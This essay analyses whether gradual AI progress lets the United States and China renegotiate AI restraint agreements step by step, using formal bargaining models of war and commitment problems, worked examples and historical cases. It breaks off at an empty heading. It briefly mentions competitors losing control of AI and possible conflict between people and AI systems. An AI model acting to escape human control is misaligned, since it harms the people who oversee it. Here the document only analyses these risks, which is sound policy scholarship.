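# Whether gradual AI progress lets rivals renegotiate agreements step by step

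## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

An agreement between rival states usually reflects their relative power when they sign it, and it comes under strain as that power changes. Artificial intelligence (AI) may now be changing the balance of power between the United States and China. The two countries might agree to restrain their work on frontier models, which are the models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, whether or not they have been released. For instance, they might cap the compute (computing power) each side uses for training, or require a waiting period before a newly built model may help improve later ones. AI progress will make any such terms outdated. The two governments could then let the agreement lapse, break it, or use serial renegotiation, which means replacing or updating an agreement at intervals as power or technology changes.

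The question matters in late 2026 because AI has begun to speed up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building new AI. The paper says slow development might let states adapt, while a self-reinforcing "intelligence explosion" might not. The US government calls the competition a race it intends to win, even as the two rival governments hold talks on AI.

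The hopeful view of serial renegotiation is that if AI capabilities grow continuously, relative power will change only slightly between one round of bargaining and the next. This change is called the per-period shift (Δ). When it is small, terms that both sides accepted last year will still be nearly acceptable this year, and a modest amendment will make them acceptable again. The stronger side would gain only a little more by breaking the agreement than by asking for better terms, and the weaker side would avoid only a slightly worse deal by breaking it. The damage from a rupture would outweigh either gain. Neither government has to trust the other for decades or guess what AI will look like in 2035, because each agreement has to last only until the next one.

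There are three main worries about renegotiating step by step. First, small shifts add up. A side that loses two points of relative power a year loses twenty in a decade, and leaders who see this coming may prefer a confrontation now to ten tolerable amendments in a row. Second, the rising side may use salami tactics, taking many gains that are each too small to be worth a strong response. Some of these may be faits accomplis, gains taken before the other side can react, which leave that side to accept or escalate. Third, progress that is smooth overall can still include sudden jumps. The philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the overall error of language models falls predictably as developers add data and compute, while performance on a particular task may stay flat and then leap.

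### Why some bargain beats breakdown

War destroys things, so two rivals who could foresee its result would both do better to agree to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon started from this point and asked what stops rational governments from reaching such a deal. The same question applies to agreements on AI.

Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing something worth 1. Each has an outside option, which is what it can secure by abandoning the bargain. A breakdown would destroy a fifth of the total and give the rest to one side or the other at even odds. That fifth is the cost of breakdown (d), here 0.2. Each side's outside option is then worth half of the remaining 0.8, or 0.4. A will accept any division that gives it at least 0.4, and B will accept any that gives A at most 0.6. Every division between those limits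 is better for both sides than breakdown, and these divisions form the bargaining range. The width of the range equals the amount a breakdown would destroy, whatever the odds, as Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem*.

If A's chance of prevailing rises from 50 to 53 per cent, the bargaining range moves up to roughly 0.42–0.62, which still includes an even split. If A gains three points every year, the even split stays within the range for four years without amendment. In the fifth year A's chance reaches 65 per cent, its outside option is worth 0.52, and it will want a little more than half. B loses a little by agreeing, but it keeps 0.48, compared with the 0.28 it could expect from a breakdown. This is the easiest case for serial renegotiation, and some theory supports it. Powell reports a 1996 model of Fearon's in which two states bargaining over territory never fight so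 long as small concessions bring only small changes in power.

### Why the bargain may fail anyway

A commitment problem arises when both sides would gain from a deal, but one side will later want to break it and nobody can force it to comply. Suppose that A's chance of prevailing will jump from 50 to 90 per cent next year and stay there. From then on, A can secure 0.72 a year by breaking the agreement, so B can count on no more than 0.28. If B forces a breakdown today and the result is permanent, it can expect 0.4 a year. To prevent that, A can credibly offer B at most everything this year and 0.28 a year afterwards, because nothing will hold A to a larger promise once it is strong.

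Whether B accepts the offer depends on its discount factor (δ), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a side values the next period's benefits relative to this period's. With a discount factor of 0.7, A's offer is worth about 1.65 to B in total and a breakdown about 1.33, so B accepts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the offer is worth 3.52 and a breakdown 4, so B breaks the agreement. Patience hurts cooperation here, though it often helps, because a patient B gives more weight to all the lean periods that follow the one good one.

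Both sides know the odds and would rather avoid the damage, and neither greed nor misunderstanding plays any part. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it also fears an attack. His historical example is the eve of the First World War. Russia might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary and Germany that it would not use its growing strength to push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth proposing because it was so plainly unenforceable. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to risk that it would not.

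A rising state can ease the problem by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which weakened the rivals' case for attacking. In an AI agreement, sharing access to a new model or accepting a tighter cap on compute might have a similar effect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries after AI had given it a decisive advantage. This looks hard, though perhaps feasible, if those adversaries are very confident that the advantage is coming and that the United States will want to exploit it. It looks much easier if they are unsure. This modestly favours gradual progress, since partial reassurance may be enough while nobody can tell who will end up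 ahead.

Uncertainty can also cause bargaining to fail. Private information is something one side knows about its own strength or intentions that the other cannot check. Suppose that, in the even contest, A and B each have private reasons to put their own chance of prevailing at 65 per cent. Each now expects 0.52 from a breakdown, so their demands add up to more than 1 and no division satisfies both. They could share what they know, but each gains from exaggerating its strength, and revealing a real capability may help the rival counter it. AI makes this problem worse. Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, because it is harder to count than planes or missiles. Goldstein, writing about conflict between people and AI systems, adds that nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into odds of victory. Two governments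 would face the same difficulty.

Slow progress might prolong the danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work), when governments have to guess at each other's capabilities. She thinks a faster, more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the hazard, because it pushes companies and states to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and the volume's editors suggest that competitive pressure may work against openness. Even so, her argument challenges the assumption that gradual progress is safe.

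### Progress, power and the pace of bargaining

The hopeful view rests on two assumptions, neither of which is guaranteed to hold. The first is that smooth progress in AI produces smooth changes in relative power. The second is that if power changes smoothly, rivals will update their agreements to keep up.

A sudden advance in AI doesn't necessarily change the relative power of rivals. If a training method doubled what frontier models can do and reached American and Chinese laboratories in the same month, both sides would be far more capable but neither would have gained on the other, so the old division of benefits would still fit. Fearon argues in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues that even a one-sided lead in AI would have little effect on the military balance between nuclear powers. A country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's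 drones are. Ideas also take time to become weapons, because factories have to build the weapons and armed forces have to learn to use them. If Fearon is right, a jump in AI would change the military balance only partly, and after a delay.

His argument is about conquest and coercion, though, and he accepts that it could matter a great deal in the short run if only one side could disable its adversary's military networks. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a leader who wrongly expects a rival to disarm his country may still attack. A perceived shift in power can therefore matter as much in bargaining as a real one.

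Relative power can also jump while AI improves smoothly. Suppose a country's nuclear deterrent rests on five submarines, and a rival's AI becomes able to track one more of them each year. The deterrent holds for four years, because a single surviving submarine can still destroy cities, and fails in the fifth. Tracking improves by the same amount every year, but nearly all of the change in power comes in the last one. Whether AI could ever do this is in dispute (Fearon thinks that no state could be confident of such a strike), but much older kinds of conflict show the same pattern. In Powell's example, a state can give up strip after strip of land with little effect on its defences, until one strip includes a mountain pass.

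The shift in power per period, Δ, depends on how often governments renegotiate as well as on AI progress. Suppose that relative power moves steadily by one percentage point a month. Governments that renegotiate monthly face a Δ of 0.01, while those that renegotiate every three years face a Δ of 0.36, which is nearly as large as the shift that broke the bargain above. However, even governments that meet every month will still face the whole of a shift that takes a week.

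### What breakdown can mean

The word covers several different events. A government can openly quit an AI agreement and go back to racing. It can stay in and cheat, for example by training a forbidden model in secret, and the agreement then stays formally in force until the other side notices. It can also sabotage the rival's AI projects or go to war.

Rendall and colleagues argue that an open AI race would put everyone at risk, since competitors who skimp on safety could lose control of AI altogether. On that view, the breakdown of an agreement would be very dangerous, even though quitting may look harmless because no fighting follows. The danger restrains a government only if its leaders believe in it.

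Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assess a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which states would respond to a rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The threat of sabotage is meant to keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does. But a government can carry out a cyberattack, or even an assassination, without admitting to it, and Mueller, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, warns that such covert attacks weaken deterrence because the victim may not know whom to punish.

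Most of the theory is about war, which is probably the least likely form of conflict. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive attack to be low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, worries more about the state that fears falling behind, because great powers that expected subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. He proposes mutual restraint and assurance to reduce that fear.

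These differences matter for the hopeful claim because the bargaining range is only as wide as the share of the total that a breakdown would destroy. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of the total, but a spell of cheating or covert sabotage would destroy only 2 per cent. At even odds, the range shrinks to 0.49–0.51. If A's chance of winning then rises by three percentage points in a year, the range moves to about 0.52–0.54 and no longer overlaps with the old one. That shift is small compared with the losses from a war, but larger than the 2 per cent the two sides avoid losing by agreeing. This calculation overstates what sabotage can achieve, because sabotage usually delays a rival and seldom settles a contest for good. Even so, gradual progress could leave two countries with plenty of reason to cheat after it has removed any good reason to fight.

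## Formal models: why small shifts in power can be bargained over

Fearon built a simple model in 1995 of how large a shift in power two rivals can bargain over, and Robert Powell developed it in a book, *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), and in articles published in 2004 and 2006. In their models, the limit depends mainly on how much a breakdown would destroy.

### The game

A is the rising side and B the declining one. In each period they divide a flow of benefits worth 1. One side proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. Fighting ends the bargaining for good. A wins the fight with probability p, and otherwise B wins. The winner takes the whole flow from then on, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of every period's benefits. Neither side can make a binding promise about a later period.

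Both sides have a discount factor of δ, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, or 10 if δ is 0.9. If they fight now, A can expect p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ). In the next period, A's chance of winning will rise from p to p + Δ and stay there.

### When bargaining must fail

B will keep the peace only if A can credibly promise it at least what it would get by fighting. In this period A can hand over everything, which is worth 1. From the next period on, A can secure (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) by fighting, so it will never settle for less than that. B can count on no more than the rest of the future flow. The most that B can get by keeping the peace is therefore

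1 + δ[1/(1 − δ) − (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)].

Since 1 + δ/(1 − δ) equals 1/(1 − δ), this is the value of the whole stream minus A's discounted payoff from fighting next period. B does better by fighting now if

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) + δ(p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1/(1 − δ).

The left side is B's payoff from fighting now plus A's discounted payoff from fighting next period, and the right side is the total to be divided. If the left side is larger, no division can satisfy both A and B, and bargaining must fail.

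To see how large a shift this takes, multiply both sides by (1 − δ) and suppose that both sides are very patient, so that δ is almost 1. The condition becomes (1 − d)(1 + Δ) > 1, or

Δ > d/(1 − d).

The threshold does not depend on the starting odds, p. If a breakdown would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so A's chance of winning would have to jump by more than 25 percentage points from one round to the next. If a breakdown would destroy only a twentieth, a jump of about 5.3 points is enough.

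Less patient sides can survive larger shifts. If the contest starts even, the smallest shifts that guarantee a breakdown, in percentage points, are roughly these:

| Share destroyed (d) | δ almost 1 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 25 | 26 | 33 |
| 5 per cent | 5.3 | 5.8 | 11 |
| 2 per cent | 2.0 | 2.6 | 7.8 |

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved a general version of the condition and found the same mechanism in models of quite different conflicts. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups, for example, the rich overthrow a democracy during a slump because the poor cannot commit to keeping taxes low once the economy recovers and the threat of a coup has passed. The poor would rather lower taxes than face a coup, but one year of low taxes isn't enough to prevent it.

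Fearon points out that the declining side also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept A's higher demands, A would gain no concessions from its new strength, and B would not need to fight now. But A knows that B will prefer to concede when next year comes.

In Fearon's 1995 model, B loses a one-time amount, c, from war instead of a share of every future period's benefits, and this changes the answer a great deal. B attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift. If c is 1, a full period's benefits, and A starts with an even chance, then a shift of about seven percentage points leads to war when the discount factor is 0.9. When it is 0.99, a shift of half a point is enough. The more patient B is, the smaller a one-time loss is relative to the value of all future benefits, whereas a permanent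 loss of a fifth is always a fifth of that value. Powell, discussing a later Fearon model with the same feature, suggests that a lasting proportional loss is the more natural assumption. That may be right for a great war, but the collapse of an AI agreement might mean two or three bad years followed by a new agreement, and very patient governments would then have much less reason to avoid it.

### How a slow decline can stay peaceful

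In Powell's 1999 model, the rising state's chance of winning a war grows by Δ in each of several periods and then levels off. A very patient declining state is sure to fight if Δ exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If power shifts slowly, the declining state appeases its rival through a series of concessions, each just large enough to make the rival prefer peace.

As a simplified example, suppose that A and B divide benefits worth 1 each year, and that A's chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 80 per cent over ten years, at three points a year. A war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each year B makes an offer that A can only accept or answer with war. Fighting at once would give A 4. Fighting a year later would give it 4.24, which is worth about 3.82 today, so B has to offer A only 0.18 in the first year to prevent an attack. The necessary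 offer rises to 0.40 by the tenth year and settles at 0.64 once A's chance of winning stops rising. Peace is worth 6 to B at the outset, compared with 4 from fighting, and it remains worth 2 more than war in every later year.

A accepts so little at first because its odds will improve if it waits. In Powell's own version, the rising state can also refuse an offer and keep what it already holds, so the declining state cannot push it below its current share.

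Showing that peace was possible here required a full schedule of acceptable offers, because Powell's inequality is only a sufficient condition for breakdown. Bargaining fails when the inequality holds, but it may also fail for other reasons when it doesn't. Colin Krainin has shown, for instance, that a series of shifts can together cause a breakdown even when each is below the threshold.

Powell's 2006 article describes another danger, which requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year. If two very patient states together spend more on deterrence than a war would destroy, at least one of them does better to attack in the hope of ending the expense. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. An AI agreement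 that required expensive inspections and constant preparation for a race might be vulnerable in a similar way, even if neither side was gaining on the other.

Powell doubts that many states face shifts as large as his condition requires. He suggested in 1999 that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause war this way, though he found it hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he adds that a state can often offset a shock by moving money from civilian spending to arms. The strongest statistical support he reports comes from American state politics, where a few seats can decide who controls a legislature. Rui de Figueiredo found that parties likely to lose control were more inclined to give the governor a line-item veto, which made their policies harder to undo. State politics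 is very different from rivalry between great powers, and Powell leaves open how much conflict the mechanism explains.

### What the result takes for granted

The game lets the two sides divide the benefits in any proportion, but some prizes look impossible to split. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of letting the candidates take turns. He thinks most disputes can be made divisible with money or concessions on other issues, much as the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Powell argues that two states could allot even an indivisible prize by lottery, with the same odds as a war and none of the damage, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. An indivisible prize therefore creates another commitment problem. If Washington and Beijing both wanted to be first to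 some AI capability, one could give way in return for chips or trade concessions. Immediate compensation would be worth far more than a promise of it later. Powell notes that borrowing or foreign aid can help, since they increase what a side can hand over now.

In the model, both sides also know each other's strength. If they don't, the side making an offer has to choose between giving away too much and risking a refusal. Suppose that A and B bargain only once, and B thinks A's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 50 or 60 per cent. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, B can offer 0.48, which A will accept either way, and keep 0.52. If B offered 0.40 instead, a strong A would fight, and B would average only 0.46, so B makes the safe offer. If war would destroy only a twentieth, the safe offer rises to 0.57 and leaves B with 0.43, while a lower offer of 0.475 gives B an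 average of about 0.45. B therefore makes the lower offer, and bargaining fails half the time. Uncertainty is thus more dangerous when a breakdown would destroy less, and a rival that can arm in secret adds to the uncertainty.

Intentions can be as hard to judge as strength. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, modelled Britain's problem in the 1930s as that of a declining state unsure what a rising state wants. The declining state would rather appease a rival with limited aims and fight one with unlimited aims, and if it must fight, it prefers to do so early. Better information does not always prevent war. In Powell's account, Britain moved towards war as it grew surer of Hitler's aims. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

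In these models, A's power grows on a fixed schedule whatever the two sides agree, but real states can bargain over the schedule. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) lets two states divide military resources as well as territory, and finds that in the basic model they never fight, however large the coming shift would have been. The rising state gives up enough of its future strength to make its promises believable. This result is encouraging for an agreement that limits AI itself, but one of Chadefaux's historical examples is less encouraging. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, and within days the two countries were at war. Chadefaux also shows that third parties, domestic politics and resources with several uses can make such bargains not worth making. Weapons in his basic model are useful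 only for fighting, but computer chips also run businesses and laboratories, so a country that gave them up to reassure a rival would lose much more than military power. If it handed them to the rival, the rival might use its new strength to demand more.

The game treats each country as a single decision-maker, but in practice leaders may gain from a war that harms their country. Suppose that whoever governs A takes nine-tenths of what the country gets and leaves a tenth to the opposition. The present leaders have a 50 per cent chance of keeping office if they settle and a 90 per cent chance if they fight and win. If each country is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the benefits, A's leaders would forgo war only if a settlement gave A about 66 per cent of the benefits, and B will concede at most 60 per cent. War follows, although both countries would do better to settle and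 the balance of power between them hasn't changed. Powell traces the failure to a shift in power inside A, where the opposition cannot commit to looking after the leaders once they lose office. Leaders who quit an AI agreement to win an election would be following the same logic.

The sides must also have a chance to bargain before each shift takes effect. That is hard if whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. A state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, so the decision to negotiate itself shifts power. Powell shows that the same threshold applies. If a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, bargaining between very patient sides fails when A's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher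 if it attacks than if B does. If the war would destroy a twentieth, the threshold is again about 5.3 points. If sabotage of AI projects strongly favoured the first to try it, bargaining could fail in this way even in a year when AI made no progress. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone often causes war. He does not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the advantage of striking first. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

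Finally, fighting in the model settles the matter permanently, so a side can "lock in" its share, as Powell puts it, before its power declines. In the earlier case, where A's chance of winning was about to jump from 50 to 90 per cent and the discount factor was 0.9, B preferred a permanent breakdown worth 4 to a peace worth 3.52. If the breakdown only held A back for a time, and B then received 0.28 a year, as it would have under the peace, B would have to hold A back for at least nine years to do better than under the peace. A cyberattack that delayed a rival's AI project by a year or two would fall far short of that.

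### Trying the formula on an AI agreement

Nobody has measured how much the collapse of an AI agreement would destroy, so these numbers are only illustrative. Let p now stand for the share of AI's benefits that A could expect from an open race, rather than its odds in a war, and suppose that collapse would destroy 2 per cent of the total. For very patient governments, the threshold is then a shift of about two points between rounds. If power moves by one point a month and the two sides revise their agreement once a year, each shift is 12 points. That is six times what it takes to guarantee the collapse of this agreement, though less than half of what it takes to guarantee a war that would destroy a fifth of the benefits. Monthly revision would cut each shift to one point, below the threshold, but Krainin's result means that the agreement could still collapse.

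The calculation assumes that B can lock in its share by leaving. In Powell's game, B fights because victory would stop A's rise. Leaving an AI agreement does not stop a rival's progress, and it frees the rival from its own obligations. Leaving helps a declining side only if the agreement was contributing to its decline. For example, a cap on compute might hold American laboratories back while Chinese ones, still below the cap, catch up. The United States could then regain ground by leaving, but it could also ask for a different cap. Because the terms themselves would be causing the shift, new terms could slow or stop it.

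The value of leaving also depends on whether the regained lead would last. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a one-year head start might grow until the other side could never catch up. Leaving would then secure a lasting advantage, and the two-point threshold would be a serious warning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to this kind of race. It argues that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence, and that commitment problems are the larger part of the danger. If the rival could instead copy the leader's methods within months, leaving would gain little, because the two governments would soon be bargaining again from much the same positions. Powell notes that his condition never holds when the same game repeats without any shift in power, and that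 sufficiently patient players can then sustain cooperation, though they might still cheat for reasons other than fear of future decline.

The 2 per cent figure may also be far too low. If both governments believed that an open race carried a one-in-ten chance of destroying everything they were bargaining over, d would be at least 0.1 and the threshold would rise to about 11 points. The loss would also be permanent, so it would matter even to very patient governments.

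## Formal models: how slow shifts can add up to a breakdown

Powell's threshold compares a declining side's position today with its rival's position one round later, but a declining government can look further ahead. Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) proves that when it does, a long run of modest shifts can make war certain even if no single shift would. How widely the proof applies depends heavily on how patient the two sides are.

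### Looking past the next round

The game is the same as before, with A rising and B declining. Let p₀ be A's chance of winning a fight today and pₜ its chance t rounds from now.

Suppose the two sides keep the peace until round t. A could fight at that point and expect pₜ(1 − d)/(1 − δ), which is worth δᵗ times as much today. A's share in the meantime cannot be less than nothing, so peace must be worth at least that discounted amount to A from the start. B will not keep the peace for less than the (1 − p₀)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) it could get by fighting today. If these two minimums add up to more than 1/(1 − δ), the value of everything there is to divide, no series of agreements can satisfy both sides. Multiplying by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

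δᵗpₜ − p₀ > d/(1 − d).

Powell's condition is the case where t is 1. Krainin lets t be any later round and picks the one in which A's discounted payoff from fighting is largest. If the inequality holds for that round, bargaining must fail before then.

Suppose A begins with a one-in-three chance of winning, a war destroys a fifth of the benefits, and the discount factor is 0.96. The right-hand side is then 0.25. If the whole shift comes in one round, 0.96 times A's new chance has to exceed 0.583, so A's chance must rise from 33 to about 61 per cent, an increase of 82 per cent. If the shift lasts twelve rounds, discounting takes away more (0.96 to the twelfth power is about 0.61), and A's chance must reach about 95 per cent. That requires growth of only about 9 per cent a round, with A gaining three percentage points in the first round and eight in the last. Each of these steps is far smaller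 than Powell's condition requires.

The result is starker when A gains a fixed Δ in each of T rounds and both sides are very patient. Discounting then drops out, and the condition becomes

TΔ > d/(1 − d).

Powell's limit on the shift in each period has become a limit on the cumulative shift, the total change over all the periods in which one side is rising. If a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, a rise of 26 points leads to a breakdown whether it comes all at once or in thirteen steps of two points. In the slow decline described earlier, the peace held while A's chance of winning rose from 50 to 80 per cent over ten years, but the discount factor was 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.995, the same ten steps of three points make war certain.

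### When spreading a shift over more time helps

The same condition can also favour slow progress. With the same starting odds, cost of war and discount factor, a rise in A's chance of winning by a factor of 1.85 causes war if it happens in one round, but need not if it takes ten. In the slower case, A reaches the same 62 per cent chance only after ten rounds, and a payoff that distant is worth only about two-thirds as much today. If B makes all the offers, peace is then worth about 16.8 to B at the outset, compared with 13.3 for war.

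Delay helps here only because future payoffs are discounted, so how much it helps depends on the discount factor and the size of the total shift. The table shows how many years a steady rise must take before Krainin's condition stops holding, if A again starts with a one-in-three chance and war would destroy a fifth of the benefits.

| Discount factor per year | A's chance rises from 33 to 62 per cent | A's chance rises from 33 to 100 per cent |
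|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.96 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 54 |
| Almost 1 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A few extra years make a real difference when governments are fairly impatient and the shift is moderate, but little when governments are patient and one side is on course for complete dominance.

The table counts years, and its figures do not depend on how often the two sides meet. Suppose two governments that had met once a year began to meet every month. The shift between meetings would shrink to about a twelfth, but each wait would also reduce the value of future payoffs by less, since a yearly discount factor of 0.96 is a monthly one of about 0.997. A's payoff from fighting in twelve years' time would be worth the same today as before, and Krainin's condition would not change.

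This undercuts part of the case for frequent renegotiation of an AI agreement. In the earlier illustration, relative power moved by one point a month and a collapse of the agreement would have destroyed 2 per cent of the total. Monthly revision kept each shift below Powell's threshold of about two points, but the cumulative shift still passes two points in the third month, however often the governments meet. For a war that would destroy a fifth of the total, very patient governments starting from even odds would pass the threshold after 26 months, and governments with a yearly discount factor of 0.96 after about three years. Frequent meetings reduce the shift either side must absorb between agreements, but B can still foresee its position in three years.

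### Years of agreement before a breakdown

Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after some delay. It isn't obvious why a side that expects to fight would wait, so a worked example helps.

Suppose that A's chance of winning a war starts at 33 per cent, rises by half a point a year for five years, and then rises by six points a year for ten. Both sides know this from the beginning. War would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and the discount factor is 0.96. In each of the first five years, B offers A slightly better terms, rising from about 17 per cent of the benefits to about 19 per cent, and A accepts, but after that B attacks.

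B waits at first because each year of peace saves the 0.2 that a war would have destroyed, while its odds of winning barely change. Just before the fast phase begins, B fights, because fighting then is worth about 12.8 to it. Waiting one more year and then fighting would give it an expected 12.2, and keeping the peace for good would give it at most 12.3.

An observer in the fifth year would have seen a perfect record of peaceful amendment. From it, the observer could have learned a good deal about the slow phase but almost nothing about what was coming. The same caution applies to any AI agreement that two governments manage to update a few times while their relative power is changing slowly. B also decides to fight just before the large gains in A's power, so the breakdown can come before anything dramatic has happened.

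### Why Powell reached a different conclusion

Powell concluded in 1999 that a declining state will meet a slow shift with a series of concessions, and that there is "nothing special about power transitions". He was disagreeing with power transition theory, an older school that predicts major wars when a rising state is catching up with a dominant one. Krainin presents his result as a link between that theory and the bargaining models. Powell's and Krainin's conclusions mostly describe different cases, although they look incompatible.

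The difference is whether A would rather fight now or wait. In the first year of the ten-year decline, with a discount factor of 0.9, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 53 per cent. Its payoff from a war therefore grows by 6 per cent, but it would have to grow by about 11 per cent a year to make up for the delay, so A's threat to fight is worth most today. B has to give A just enough to keep it from fighting, and B keeps everything that a war would have destroyed. This holds however long A's rise lasts. Krainin's condition gives the same answer, because the left-hand side of his inequality is zero when δᵗpₜ is largest at t = 0.

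In the twelve-round example, A's chance of winning grows by 9 per cent a round, and growth of only about 4 per cent would make up for the delay, so A would much rather wait than fight. B would like A to give something up in return for the delay, but B already takes all of each round's benefits and A has nothing else to hand over. A's main asset is its future strength, and it can't make a binding promise to share the gains from that.

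Powell had economic growth in mind, and his conclusion may well hold for ordinary growth. It is less reassuring if AI shifts relative power by several per cent a year. The answer also depends on how much each government values the future, which nobody can observe. A government that thinks in decades would react differently to the same trend than one focused on the next election.

Another assumption makes Krainin's condition too lenient. His inequality allows for a peace in which A receives nothing while it is rising, which few rising powers would accept. Suppose that A holds a third of the benefits and that, as in Powell's 1999 model, B cannot push A below what A already holds. With a rise lasting ten rounds and the other numbers from the twelve-round example, a breakdown is then certain if A's chance of winning grows by a factor of about 2.0, compared with about 2.6 if A would accept receiving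 nothing.

Laboratory evidence does not yet distinguish between the two views. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which the odds of winning moved towards the rising side between the stages. They found fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller. But the game had only one shift, so the per-period shift and the cumulative shift were the same, and the finding fits Powell and Krainin equally well.

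### If the rising side can choose to stop

In Krainin's model, A's power grows no matter what the two sides agree to. Chadefaux showed that states may avoid war by bargaining over power itself, and Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) study a similar possibility in a long transition. In their model, A decides in every round whether to arm. Arming immediately shifts the balance by Δ but uses resources that A could otherwise have consumed.

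They first find another way for a slow shift to cause war. A war would settle the dispute and let A stop paying for arms. To keep the peace while A goes on arming, B has to compensate A for the expense every round. Suppose arming costs A 0.1 a year, a war would permanently destroy 0.05 a year, and the discount factor is 0.96. The war would then cost 1.25 in present value. Roughly twenty years of arming would cost more than that, so B prefers to fight at the start if the transition will last longer. The size of each year's shift hardly matters, as long as A finds arming worthwhile.

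The same model also allows a much better outcome, which the paper calls a grand bargain. B offers A a fixed share that is larger than the minimum needed to avoid war, and A stops arming. If A arms anyway, B fights. This threat is believable only because A would still have many steps left. The step A had just taken would already have changed the odds, so B would be fighting to prevent the later ones. If A had only one step left, B would gain nothing by fighting after A took it, and A would know that. The model does not predict whether two states will reach the bargain, because war is also a stable outcome under the same conditions.

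A grand bargain can survive some change in power that A does not choose, such as ordinary economic growth. In the example above, if each round of arming shifts the odds by 1.5 points, the most durable fixed division would survive a total drift of about four points before the two sides had to renegotiate. An AI agreement of this kind would stop or slow the work that was shifting the balance, and regular amendments would adjust for the remaining drift. It would rely much less on renegotiation than would a series of concessions to a rival that was still building. But B would have to notice any violation while much of the shift in power could still be prevented, and the agreement would be enforced by the threat of war.

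Frendem and colleagues illustrate the argument with Britain and Russia in Central Asia. In 1873, 1885 and 1895, Britain made limited concessions over particular disputes, while Russia continued to expand. Around the turn of the century, new Russian railways convinced British officials that the pressure on India would soon grow much faster. Lord George Hamilton, the secretary of state for India, wrote that "time is on Russia's side". Edward Grey, later foreign secretary, called further piecemeal concessions "intolerable" and preferred a general settlement. Several cabinet ministers instead argued for war in October 1904, after a Russian fleet mistakenly fired on British fishing boats at Dogger Bank.

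The two governments reached a general settlement in 1907 covering Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. Russia agreed not to build railways in the British zone and dropped its plan for a line from Tashkent to the Afghan border, which had particularly worried the British. The sequence matches the theory well, with three decades of small adjustments followed by a choice between war and a larger settlement. It is only one case, though, and Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 and the rise of Germany gave Britain and Russia other reasons to settle. Nobody can say how long the agreement would have lasted, because the Soviet government renounced the tsar's treaties in 1918.

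### Uncertain trends, third parties and unfinished wars

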